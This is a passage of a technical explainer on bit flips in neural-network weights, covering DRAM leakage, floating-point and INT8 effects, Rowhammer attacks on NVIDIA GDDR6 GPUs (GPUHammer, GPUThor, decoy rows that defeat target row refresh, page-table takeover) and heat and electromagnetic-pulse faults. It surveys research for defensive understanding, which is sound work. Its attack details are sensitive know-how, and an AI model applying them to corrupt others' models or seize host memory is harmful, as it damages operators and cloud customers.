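# Bit flips in neural network weights: physical causes, and detection and repair by redundant copies

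## How weights are stored, and what one flipped bit does to a number

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The weights are the learned numbers in those chains. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good enough, and afterwards they determine what the network computes. A large language model has billions of weights. A computer stores each one as a short row of bits, commonly 4 to 32, and each bit is a physical state in a memory chip.

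A bit flip is a stored 0 that the hardware reads as 1, or the reverse. Heat, radiation, an electromagnetic pulse, laser light or a hostile program on the same machine can cause one, often without any error message. Many flips are harmless, but a few wreck the network's output, and much depends on which bit of the number changed. The defences all rely on redundancy. Error-correcting codes add extra bits that the hardware can use to recover the correct ones. A fingerprint, a short value computed from a block of weights, reveals later changes to that block. Operators can also keep several full copies of the model and compare them, but this fails if all the copies have the same error.

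### Where the weights sit

A trained model is stored as a file on a disk or on NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power. According to NVIDIA, software loads the model by reading the weights from storage into the CPU's main memory, then transferring them to the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. During computation, blocks of weights also pass through small caches on the processor chip.

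These places use different memory technologies, which *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) compares. The caches use SRAM (static random-access memory), which has six transistors per bit and holds its state as long as the power stays on. Main memory and GPU memory use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit. DRAM is therefore much denser, and it holds most of a running model.

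GPUs use two main types of DRAM. Workstation cards such as NVIDIA's A4000 to A6000 use GDDR6 (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*). Data-centre GPUs use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), a stack of DRAM chips next to the processor. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM4 for each GPU in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, enough for about 144 billion weights at two bytes each.

Stacking makes memory less reliable. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two fleet studies. Huawei counted a mean of 35 errors per HBM2 device per month, while ByteDance counted 0.07 per device per month in ordinary DDR4 server memory. The machines and workloads differed, so the factor of 500 is rough. Newer HBM also corrects many errors inside the chip before they can be detected from outside.

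Some microcontrollers in sensors and appliances have only a few kilobytes of working memory. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) point out in *The Weight of a Bit* that developers must compress a model heavily to fit it into the SRAM and flash of such a device, which often removes the spare capacity that helps a large network tolerate an error.

Many services run the same model on many GPUs, and each copy, held in its own memory, is called a replica. Data-parallel training also uses replicas, which process different data and then all apply the same combined update. An error that arises in one replica's memory stays there unless something copies it to the others, but an error in the file they all load from reaches every replica.

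### Charge, leakage and refresh

A DRAM cell is a capacitor behind a switch. To read a cell, the memory controller opens its whole row. The switches in that row close, each capacitor shares its charge with a wire (the bitline), and a sense amplifier turns the small change in voltage into a 0 or 1 (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025, *ColumnDisturb*). A full capacitor means 1 in a "true cell" and 0 in an "anti-cell".

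The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away over time. *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026) models the cell as a capacitance C that drains through a resistance R. The product RC is the cell's time constant, and the cell can typically be read reliably for no longer than this time. After that, the signal on the bitline may not clear the sense amplifier's threshold, and the amplifier can misread the bit. Yüksel and colleagues give retention times that range from milliseconds to many hours across cells.

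To counter the leakage, the controller refreshes every row on a fixed schedule by reading it and writing it back at full charge. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) gives the usual refresh window as 64 or 32 milliseconds at chip temperatures up to 85 °C, and half that between 85 and 95 °C. The controller spreads the refreshes over thousands of commands, one every 7.8 or 3.9 microseconds at normal temperature. Repeatedly activating nearby rows can drain a cell before its next refresh, an effect called Rowhammer.

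Refresh writes back whatever bit the sense amplifier reads. If a cell's charge has already fallen below the threshold, refresh writes the wrong bit at full strength, and the error is then as stable as correct data.

Leakage empties charged capacitors, so it turns 1 into 0 in a true cell and 0 into 1 in an anti-cell. These two flips have very different effects on a floating-point weight.

### Transient, persistent and silent faults

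A transient fault alters a value once, as the hardware reads it or computes with it, but doesn't change the stored value. A persistent fault leaves a wrong value in memory until something overwrites it. Li and colleagues note that weights typically do not change during inference (running a trained model), so a flipped weight can keep distorting answers until someone reloads the model.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared flips in stored weights with flips in intermediate results. They flipped single random bits in three language models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and gave the models programming problems from the HumanEval test. Without faults, the models solved 42.4% of the problems on average. A flip in an intermediate result while the model processed the prompt lowered that to 40.2%, and a flip in a stored weight at the same stage lowered it to 38.2%. The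 flipped intermediate result affected a single pass through the network, whereas the damaged weight was used in every later pass too.

Terms vary between papers. Huang and colleagues use "transient" for both kinds of fault, and Breier and colleagues use it for flips in stored memory. Hardware engineers also use "permanent fault" for a defect in the circuit itself. A defective arithmetic unit can cause repeated transient faults, because each wrong result is a new error and the stored inputs remain correct. During training, though, a wrong result can enter the weight update, which leaves a wrong weight in memory and makes the fault persistent.

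Silent data corruption is a wrong value that no hardware or software check reports. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four possible outcomes of a hardware fault, using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. The other three are a benign fault, which leaves the output unaffected; an error that the hardware detects and corrects; and an error that the hardware detects but cannot repair, though the operator at least gets a warning.

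Recent evidence from large training clusters points to processors rather than memory as the source of silent corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's fleet and found faults in the computing logic, not in the memory, which was protected by error-correcting codes. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at the same company and attributed all the corruption it detected to faulty GPUs on which errors recur. These results hold for well-protected memory under normal use, but are weak evidence about microcontrollers without error correction or memory under deliberate attack.

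Faulty logic also tends to damage more than one bit. Tung and colleagues simulated defects in a data-centre GPU at the level of single logic gates. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one. A single flip is therefore a poor model of the errors a defective processor makes. It is still the smallest error that a memory can hold, and larger errors are combinations of single flips.

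### Number formats

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base 2. A sign bit s gives plus or minus, a group of exponent bits e sets the scale, and the mantissa bits m supply the digits:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − b) × 1.m

Here b is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents, and 1.m means a 1 followed by the mantissa as a binary fraction. The three common formats divide their bits differently.

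| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Offset b | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 65,504 |

Two exponent patterns have special meanings. All zeros stands for zero and some extremely small numbers. All ones stands for infinity if the mantissa is zero, and otherwise for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.

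INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127. Software converts a weight r to an integer q = round(r/S) + Z, where S is a scale that many weights share and Z is an offset, often zero. In this format, called two's complement, the top bit is worth −128 and the other seven are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Ko and colleagues work out how a single bit flip changes a floating-point number. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changes x by at most half its size, and each lower bit changes it by up to half as much as the bit above. Flipping an exponent bit with place value 2^p multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), so the factors for the five lowest exponent bits are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, and a flip from 1 to 0 divides it, which can shrink a weight to nearly zero but cannot make it huge.

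An integer has no exponent bits, so a single flip in an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps of size S. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) show that if each of B bits flips independently with a small probability p, the expected squared error of one weight is about p(4^B − 1)/3, in units of S². With eight bits that is about 21,845p, and the top bit accounts for three quarters of it. For floating-point weights, they had to exclude infinities and NaN because the average would not be finite otherwise.

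### One weight, one flipped bit

A weight of 0.02, which is an ordinary size, is 1.28 × 2^−6 in binary scientific notation. FP16 adds an offset of 15 to the exponent and stores it as 9, or 01001 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 11001, or 25. This multiplies the weight by 2^16, giving 1.28 × 2^10, or 1,311 with the mantissa rounded to ten bits.

In BF16 and FP32 the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001. Flipping its top bit, which is worth 128 in these formats, raises the exponent to 249 and multiplies the weight by 2^128, to about 7 × 10^36. BF16 uses two bytes, like FP16, but its wider exponent covers a larger range of values. This is useful in training, but it also makes the largest error that one flip can cause much larger.

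INT8 with a scale of 0.001 and no offset stores the weight 0.02 as 20, or 00010100 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes the stored value to 20 − 128 = −108, so the network computes with −0.108. The weight now has the wrong sign and more than five times its correct magnitude, but it is still within the range the format can represent.

| Format | Top exponent bit flips (INT8: top bit) | Lowest bit flips |
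|---|---|---|
| FP32 | about 7 × 10^36 | changes by about 0.000000002 |
| BF16 | about 7 × 10^36 | changes by about 0.0001 |
| FP16 | 1,311 | changes by about 0.00002 |
| INT8, scale 0.001 | −0.108 | 0.021 |

Flipping the lowest bit hardly matters in any of the four formats. The change is largest in INT8, where it equals one step of the scale.

The other exponent bits are much less dangerous than the top one. In BF16, the next four exponent bits of 0.02 are already 1, so flipping any of them shrinks the weight to nearly nothing. Flipping one of the last three gives 0.32, 0.08 or 0.01. Only the top exponent bit, one of sixteen bits in the number, can make this weight enormous. The same is true of any ordinary weight of magnitude below 2, because its top exponent bit is 0. In experiments with FP16, Huang and colleagues likewise found that specific exponent bits dominated the severity of the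 damage. If the memory stores the bits unaltered, leakage can cause the dangerous flip from 0 to 1 in an anti-cell but not in a true cell.

Weights with a magnitude of at least 1 and less than 2 are a special case because their stored exponent is 127 in BF16 and FP32 (15 in FP16). In binary, that is a 0 followed by ones, so flipping the top bit produces all ones. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and every other weight in the range becomes NaN. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives the result for an FP32 value of 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10^38 instead of NaN. Software can easily test for NaN and infinity, but that test misses a weight that has changed to a finite value such as 1,311.

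Newer 4-bit formats add another weak point, the scale shared by a block of weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes MXFP4, in which 32 weights share one scale, and NVFP4, in which 16 do. Each 4-bit element has a magnitude between 0 and 6 times the scale, so a flip inside one element does limited harm, but a flip in the scale changes every weight in the block. The MXFP4 scale consists only of eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one can multiply or divide all 32 weights by 2^128. A flip in a scale S also changes all the INT8 weights that share it.

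A physical disturbance flips a bit, which changes the value of a weight, and that error can change the network's output as it passes through the rest of the network. Defences that detect or repair such errors act at different stages. An error-correcting code checks the bits as they leave the memory, a fingerprint covers a block of weights, and a comparison between replicas can examine either the weights or the outputs.

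## Flipping bits by repeated memory access: Rowhammer

Rowhammer flips bits using only software, whereas most other physical causes require some influence over the hardware or its surroundings. A program repeatedly reads from its own memory until bits flip in neighbouring memory, which may belong to another user. Researchers have known for more than a decade that this happens in the main memory of ordinary computers. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto produced the effect in the memory of a graphics card and ruined an image classifier with a single flip.

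### How activating one row drains its neighbours

A DRAM chip groups its rows into banks. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that each bank of the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, has 65,536 rows of 2 KB. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so to read from a different row, the memory controller has to close the open one and activate the new one.

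Every activation slightly disturbs the rows nearby. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, describes the disturbance as electromagnetic interference that makes charge leak faster, most strongly in the rows directly next to the active one. A single activation does no harm, because the next refresh restores the little charge that the neighbours lost. But thousands of activations between two refreshes can leave a cell low on charge when it would otherwise have lasted many refresh windows. If the charge is below the reading threshold when the next refresh arrives, the refresh writes the wrong bit back to the cell, where it persists. The row that the program keeps activating is called the aggressor, and the row that loses charge is called the victim.

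The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit between two refreshes of the victim row. It has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly, from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in the LPDDR4 memory used in phones. Lin and colleagues measured a minimum of 12,300 on the A6000.

Ordinary refresh is too slow to prevent this. Two activations in the same bank must be about 45 nanoseconds apart, so 12,300 of them take roughly 0.55 milliseconds. The A6000 refreshes each row every 23 milliseconds, which is long enough to reach the threshold about forty times.

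### Weak cells

Few cells flip even under heavy hammering. Small manufacturing differences make some cells leak faster or react more strongly to their neighbours, and the locations of these weak cells are fixed for the life of the chip. The same hammering therefore tends to flip the same bits again. Hu and colleagues found 11 flips in four banks of one A6000 with a simple version of the attack, and could trigger six of them consistently. With a better version, they reproduced those six in every trial. The same bits don't always flip, because a weak cell's behaviour also depends on the bits stored around it, and temperature changes how much hammering it takes to flip the cell.

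This regularity lets the attacker map the weak cells in advance. It also limits repair, because reloading the model restores the correct weight but puts it back in the same weak cell, which can flip again. Weak cells are in different places on different cards, so if hammering corrupts a weight in one replica, there is no reason to expect the same wrong weight in a replica on another card.

Each cell also tends to flip in only one direction, because hammering drains charge just as ordinary leakage does. True cells usually flip to 0 and anti-cells to 1. GDDR6 seems to flip mostly to 1. Six of the eight flips in GPUHammer were from 0 to 1, and Hu and colleagues, using a stronger attack, counted 347 flips from 0 to 1 on one card and 32 from 1 to 0. These proportions depend partly on the test data, because a cell that already holds a 0 cannot flip to 0. But Lin and colleagues used test data with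 equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and most of the flips in their small sample were still to 1.

For floating-point weights this is the worse direction, because only a flip to 1 in the top exponent bit makes a weight enormous.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on the GPU that holds the victim's model, but needs only ordinary user rights and no physical access. Lin and colleagues assumed an arrangement that some cloud services use, in which several customers take turns on one GPU while their data stays in its memory. A GPU with a single owner is also exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script downloads, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

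The victim's weights must also lie on a weak cell, close to rows that the attacker can activate. Attackers can look for weak cells only in memory that the system has given them. They then have to release the piece with a suitable weak cell and hope that the victim's model is placed there, which works if the software hands out freed memory in a predictable order. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest memory managers that delay or randomise reuse, and drivers that change the layout of physical memory from run to run. Both measures use some extra memory or reduce speed somewhat.

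Separating customers works better. NVIDIA's multi-instance mode gives each user separate memory channels, and its confidential-computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. GPUHammer can flip bits in another customer's weights only if the attacker and victim share a memory bank, and in both modes they do not.

The attack also assumed that the card's error correction was off. That is the default on GDDR6 cards, because error correction takes up memory and slows the card down.

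Later attacks targeted page tables instead of weights. A GPU uses a page table to translate a program's addresses into physical locations, and one wrong bit in the table can give the program access to memory it has no right to use. Hu and colleagues flipped such a bit and gained read and write access to all the memory of the GPU and its host computer, in 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. An attacker with that access can overwrite any weight with any value, along with any fingerprints in the same machine's memory.

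### Target row refresh and its limits

Since DDR4, memory makers have built a defence called target row refresh into their chips. The chip keeps a short list of rows with many recent activations and refreshes their neighbours during some of the regular refresh commands. This restores the neighbours' charge before they reach the threshold, so an attacker who hammers just one or two rows cannot flip bits.

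This defence is weak because the list is short. Lin and colleagues inferred from their experiments that the A6000's memory can track 16 rows per bank, out of 65,536. An attacker can therefore activate many other rows, known as decoys, along with the aggressor. The decoys displace the aggressor from the list, so its neighbours don't get their extra refresh. Some chips sample activations at certain moments instead of counting them, so an aggressor can also avoid detection by being active between samples.

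Decoys leave fewer activations for the aggressor row, because a bank can handle only so many between two refreshes. In GPUHammer, the aggressor got about 16,000 activations per refresh window, and the eight cells that flipped had thresholds between 12,300 and roughly 16,000. The attack could barely flip the weakest cells on the card, which probably explains why it found so few.

A chip that counts the activations of every row has no list to overflow. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has defined such a scheme for DDR5, called per-row activation counting. It has also defined refresh management, in which the controller gives the chip extra time for refreshes when a bank is busy. The GDDR6 standard includes refresh management too. Refresh management helps only if controllers implement it, and according to Hu and colleagues, recent studies found that the memory controllers of DDR5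 computers do not.

### GPUHammer

Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA GPUs: a workstation A6000 and a laptop RTX 3080, both with GDDR6 memory, and a cloud A100 with HBM2e memory. They switched off the GPUs' optional error correction and hammered four banks on each, for about 30 hours per bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips. Each tested bank had at least one, and no memory row had more than one. The other two GPUs had none.

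Four banks are about 1% of the A6000's memory, so the whole card may well contain several hundred such cells. The zero counts for the other two GPUs are hard to interpret. The laptop's memory chips may have a higher threshold. HBM2e differs more fundamentally in design, may use a different form of target row refresh, and has error correction inside the chip that can hide single flips.

The team then attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights on the A6000, using four of the cells that flip from 0 to 1. They made 50 attempts for each cell and classifier, each time shifting the model in memory by a random distance so that the flip hit a different weight. They reported the most damaging attempt. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that each classifier labelled correctly, for two of the four cells.

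| Classifier | Undamaged | One flip in a top exponent bit | One flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. One flip took ResNet50 from about 80% to that level.

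The two columns differ because of where each weak cell lies within a weight. An FP16 weight fills exactly two bytes, and moving the model changed which weight lay on the weak cell but not which of its 16 bits. Two of the four cells always hit the top exponent bit, while the other two always hit a mantissa bit and changed the weight by a few per cent at most. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the attack on FP32 models did little damage. BF16 was not tested, but its top exponent bit is in the same position as in FP16, so the same two cells would hit it.

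Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes a single flip look more reliably destructive than it is. After two attempts with one of the exponent cells, the classifiers had lost an average of only 20% of their accuracy. After eight attempts the loss was above 99%, so an attacker who can retry a few times is likely to succeed.

### From 16 flips per gigabyte to 377,000

Four more attacks on GDDR6 followed in 2026: GeForge, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor. In their GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues compare them by flips per gigabyte of hammered memory, with error correction off. For scale, they include Blacksmith, a 2022 attack on the DDR4 memory used in ordinary computers.

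| Attack | Memory | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| Blacksmith | DDR4 | up to 550,000 |

The attacks improved over that year. Earlier ones mostly spread their activations evenly over aggressors and decoys. GPUThor gives the aggressors a much larger share and still keeps them off the tracking list, which raises the activations per aggressor from about 16,000 to as many as 110,000 per refresh window. This flips cells that attacks could not flip in 2025. The memory itself did not get worse, as the lowest threshold that the team measured on the A6000 was again 12,300.

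When the GPUThor team ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor caused 143 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. GPUThor's headline figure of up to 23,500 times overstates the progress because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000, which is a less vulnerable card.

Even cards of the same model differ widely. Hu and colleagues' figure of 758 comes from four banks of a single A6000. Across 16 cards of that model, they found between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, with a mean of 1,032. GPUHammer's method averaged 44 on those cards, almost three times the 16 that GPUHammer reported. The differences between 16, 18 and 45 in the table are therefore too small to mean much, but the increases to GDDRHammer and GPUThor are real.

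A language model with eight billion two-byte weights fills about 15 GB. At GPUHammer's rate, that much memory contains roughly 240 cells that the attack can flip. If they are spread evenly over the 16 bit positions, about 15 of them hold a top exponent bit. At GPUThor's rate on the A5000, the attack can flip more than 5 million cells, of which about 350,000 hold a top exponent bit. These cells would not all flip at once, because GPUThor measured its rate by hammering each bank for 24 hours. But the fastest campaign on the A5000 found about one new flip per second.

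Speed matters for the page-table attack too, because it can use only flips in certain locations. On the A6000, the whole attack took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. With so many weak cells, two can fall within the same small block of data, and GPUThor caused errors that the card's error correction could not repair.

### Is anyone using it?

*Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 papers on such attacks, with 48 experiments between them. At the time, no Rowhammer attack was known outside academic research. The effect itself is not in doubt, since the first publication, in 2014, found it in 110 of 129 memory modules. But the reviewers question how well the later experiments show the real danger. They criticise small samples, attackers with more power than real ones would have, unrealistic scenarios, results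 that other teams cannot compare, hardware of unknown age and wear, and poorly chosen measures of success.

Several of these criticisms apply to the GPU experiments. GPUHammer found flips on only one card. GPUThor used one card from each of four GPU models, and three of the cards were in the cloud, where the team could not determine who had made the memory. The attack on the classifiers requires a victim who shares the GPU with the attacker and keeps reloading the neural network until a flip does enough damage. It also requires error correction to be off and the memory manager to be predictable.

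However, the sample size is now less of a concern. Hu and colleagues, who work at other institutions, ran GPUHammer's code on their own A6000 and got 11 flips in four banks, close to the original eight. Their wider test found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards. These results are good evidence that the A6000 is generally vulnerable, but the tests did not examine whether anyone attacks it in practice.

The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring. Without error correction, a flipped weight leaves no record, and an operator who notices bad output may just reload the model. The review also predates the four attacks of 2026, which made the method much faster. I expect a real attacker would have easier options in most systems, but slowness is no longer a good reason to rule out Rowhammer.

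### HBM, newer GPUs and NVIDIA's advice

Data-centre GPUs use HBM, and nobody has yet reported a successful Rowhammer attack on one, but laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations. In tests on complete GPUs, GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30, which uses HBM2.

Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight RTX 6000 cards of the Ada generation, which followed Ampere, the generation of the A4000 to A6000. GPUThor had no effect on the Ada cards tested either, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. But it also failed on the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, which are Ampere GPUs with GDDR6, so the generation alone does not determine whether a GPU is vulnerable to the attack. The GPUThor paper suggests that the chips may use different versions of target row refresh, or that some may use refresh management.

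These negative results are tentative. The GPUThor team searched only 1 GB on each of the additional GPUs, using attack patterns developed for the vulnerable cards. Even the A6000 looked fairly resistant in 2025, when days of hammering produced eight flips. The Next Web reports that the researchers also found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper's list of tested GPUs includes no card with GDDR7 or with HBM3, the memory used in the H100. Both memory types also correct single flips inside the chip, which would make a negative result harder to interpret.

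NVIDIA has changed its advice as the attacks have changed. In July 2025 it urged customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD, whose Radeon cards also use GDDR6, recommended the same protection in its bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025), which lists the products with this memory but reports no flips on them. The GPUThor team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August.

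OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised that notice for its members. According to the summary, researchers demonstrated flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises operators to restrict which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach, which blocks or limits the takeover of the host machine. It further advises them to watch for corrected errors, unexpected resets and retired memory rows, and to reconsider which users share a GPU. NVIDIA suggests its data-centre products for systems that need more assurance. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem, because the weak cells are in the hardware.

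## Heat, electromagnetic pulses, laser light and radiation

Unlike Rowhammer, the disturbances in this section add energy from outside the chip, and they act on different parts of it. Heat speeds up leakage in every memory cell it reaches. An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in the wiring and can change millions of bits at once. A laser can target one bit position, whereas a particle of radiation strikes at random. The errors also last for different lengths of time, which determines whether reloading the weights helps and whether checking the stored weights can detect them.

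### Retention failures in hot memory

DRAM cells leak charge faster when hot, so memory controllers double the refresh rate above 85 °C. If a chip gets too hot for its refresh rate, the cells that leak fastest lose their bits before the next refresh, and the errors remain after the chip cools.

Heat from an ordinary lamp can flip bits in memory. In a 2003 experiment, researchers opened a desktop PC and heated its memory chips with a spotlight bulb. Between 80 and 100 °C, isolated bits began to fail at random. At about 100 °C, the researchers could limit the errors to ten memory words or fewer, with about ten wrong bits in each. In early attempts, they caused so many errors that the operating system crashed and damaged its own files on the disk.

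The researchers wanted to break the security of the Java software on the PC, but they couldn't choose which bits failed, so their program filled much of the memory with data arranged to make a flip in any of many places useful to the attack. This worked in roughly 70% of about 15 trials. Large neural networks also fill much of the memory of the machines that run them, so a random heat fault will probably hit a weight, though most such flips do little harm.

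Heat is hard to aim from outside a closed case, so an attacker would have to warm the whole computer, and the processor might fail before the memory does. Overheating is more plausible as an accident, for example after a fan breaks.

### How temperature changes Rowhammer

Temperature also affects how easily a cell flips under hammering, but more heat doesn't always make it easier. Orosa, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities*, tested 272 DDR3 and DDR4 chips from four manufacturers between 50 and 90 °C. They turned off the chips' defences, and kept each test short so that ordinary leakage could not cause the flips.

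Each vulnerable cell flipped within its own temperature range. At least 98% of the vulnerable cells from every manufacturer flipped at all the tested temperatures within their range. Depending on the manufacturer, between 10 and 30% of the vulnerable cells flipped at every temperature from 50 to 90 °C. Some cells had a much narrower range, and 0.4% of one manufacturer's vulnerable cells flipped at 70 °C but not at 65 or 75 °C.

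The total number of flips rose with temperature in chips from three manufacturers and fell in chips from the fourth. Temperature also changed the Rowhammer threshold of individual rows, which is the number of activations needed to cause the first flip. When the team heated one manufacturer's chips from 50 to 55 °C, the threshold rose in 65% of the rows. At 90 °C, it was higher than at 50 °C in only 45% of the rows, so most rows had become easier to flip.

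Orosa and colleagues suspect that charge traps, tiny defects that capture and release electrons, cause this behaviour. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, a cell with such a trap became easier to flip as it warmed to a certain temperature, then harder to flip above it. If this turning point differs from cell to cell, each cell is most vulnerable in its own temperature range, and the average vulnerability of a chip's cells can rise or fall as the chip warms. The explanation fits the measurements, but the team did not examine the traps directly.

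Orosa, Rührmair and colleagues (2022), in *SpyHammer*, repeated the measurements in steps of 1 °C on 12 DDR4 modules, three identical ones from each of four manufacturers. As the temperature increased, the number of flips fell in Samsung's modules and rose in those from Micron, Hynix and Nanya. Modules of the same model and production week followed similar curves, although one had about 2.5 times as many flips as another. The pattern was regular enough that, for a module measured beforehand, the team could infer its temperature from the flips alone to within 2.5 °C in 90% of cases.

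A test for weak cells at one temperature is incomplete, because a list made on a cool, idle machine would leave out cells that flip only when heavy use heats the memory. None of these chips was GDDR6 or HBM, so the exact ranges may not apply to GPUs.

Heat has a more consistent effect on a related disturbance called RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time. According to *RowPress* (2023), every vulnerable type of chip needed fewer activations to flip a bit at 65 °C than at 50 °C, and fewer still at 80 °C. A master's thesis completed at the end of 2025 combined the two effects on four heated DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. Heat strengthened the disturbance and extended it to more distant rows. Some modules had hundreds of these distant flips at 50 °C, while others had few but had more retention failures. Target row refresh did not adequately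 protect the heated modules.

### How an electromagnetic pulse changes memory

A coil close to a chip can disturb it without touching it. A short, strong current through the coil creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, and the metal wiring in the chip forms loops that pick the field up. By Faraday's law, the voltage induced in a loop is

ε = −dΦ/dt

where Φ is the magnetic flux through the loop and t is time. A fast change in the field therefore induces a high voltage. This can switch a transistor at the wrong moment or alter a signal on its way to or from the memory. The field passes through the plastic package, so the attacker doesn't have to open the chip.

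Breier and colleagues measured how much damage one pulse can do and how much the damage depends on the number format. They tested four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11), each with its weights stored in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4 (4-bit integers from −8 to 7). They applied the pulses to a separate 4 MB SRAM chip without error correction. Most of the models were larger than the chip, so the team divided them into 352 pieces of up to 4 MB. They loaded one piece into the chip, applied a single pulse, read the piece back and put it into an otherwise undamaged model. An ordinary GPU then ran the model on 4,096 ImageNet pictures.

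On average, one pulse changed 6.0% of the bits in FP32, 6.1% in FP16, 7.5% in INT8 and 6.2% in INT4. In a full 4 MB piece, that is at least two million bits. The error rates were similar across formats, but the effects on accuracy were very different. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the models labelled correctly after a pulse damaged different parts of the model.

| Model and format | Undamaged | First piece | Middle piece | Last piece |
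|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53.05 |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.19 |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.03 | 20.21 |

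The accuracy of the floating-point ResNets, which are not in the table, fell to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing. VGG-11 in FP16 was the only floating-point model that kept much of its accuracy, and only when the pulse hit its last piece, which was just 1.4 MB.

VGG-11 in INT8 keeps an accuracy of around 70% only when the pulse hits the middle of the model, though the paper's summary gives the figure without this condition. Damage to the first piece ruined every model in every format.

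VGG-11 tolerates damage in the middle because of one huge layer with about 103 million weights, or 98 MB in INT8. A 4 MB piece covers about 4% of that layer, and the pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes in the piece, so only about 0.6% of the layer's weights changed. The first few layers fit entirely into the first piece, and errors in them affect all later layers.

### Why the integer models did better

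A single pulse turned about 1.3% of the weights in a piece into NaN in FP32, and 0.1% in FP16. The remaining weights could become enormous. In one piece of ResNet-18, they lay between −1.04 and 0.76 before the pulse and spread over almost the full FP32 range afterwards, up to about 3.4 × 10^38. A few such values are enough to dominate a calculation, but INT8 weights can't grow this large.

A 4 MB piece holds about four million INT8 weights but only about one million FP32 weights. In the middle of VGG-11, the pulse therefore damaged a much smaller share of the FP32 model than of the INT8 model, yet only the FP32 model collapsed.

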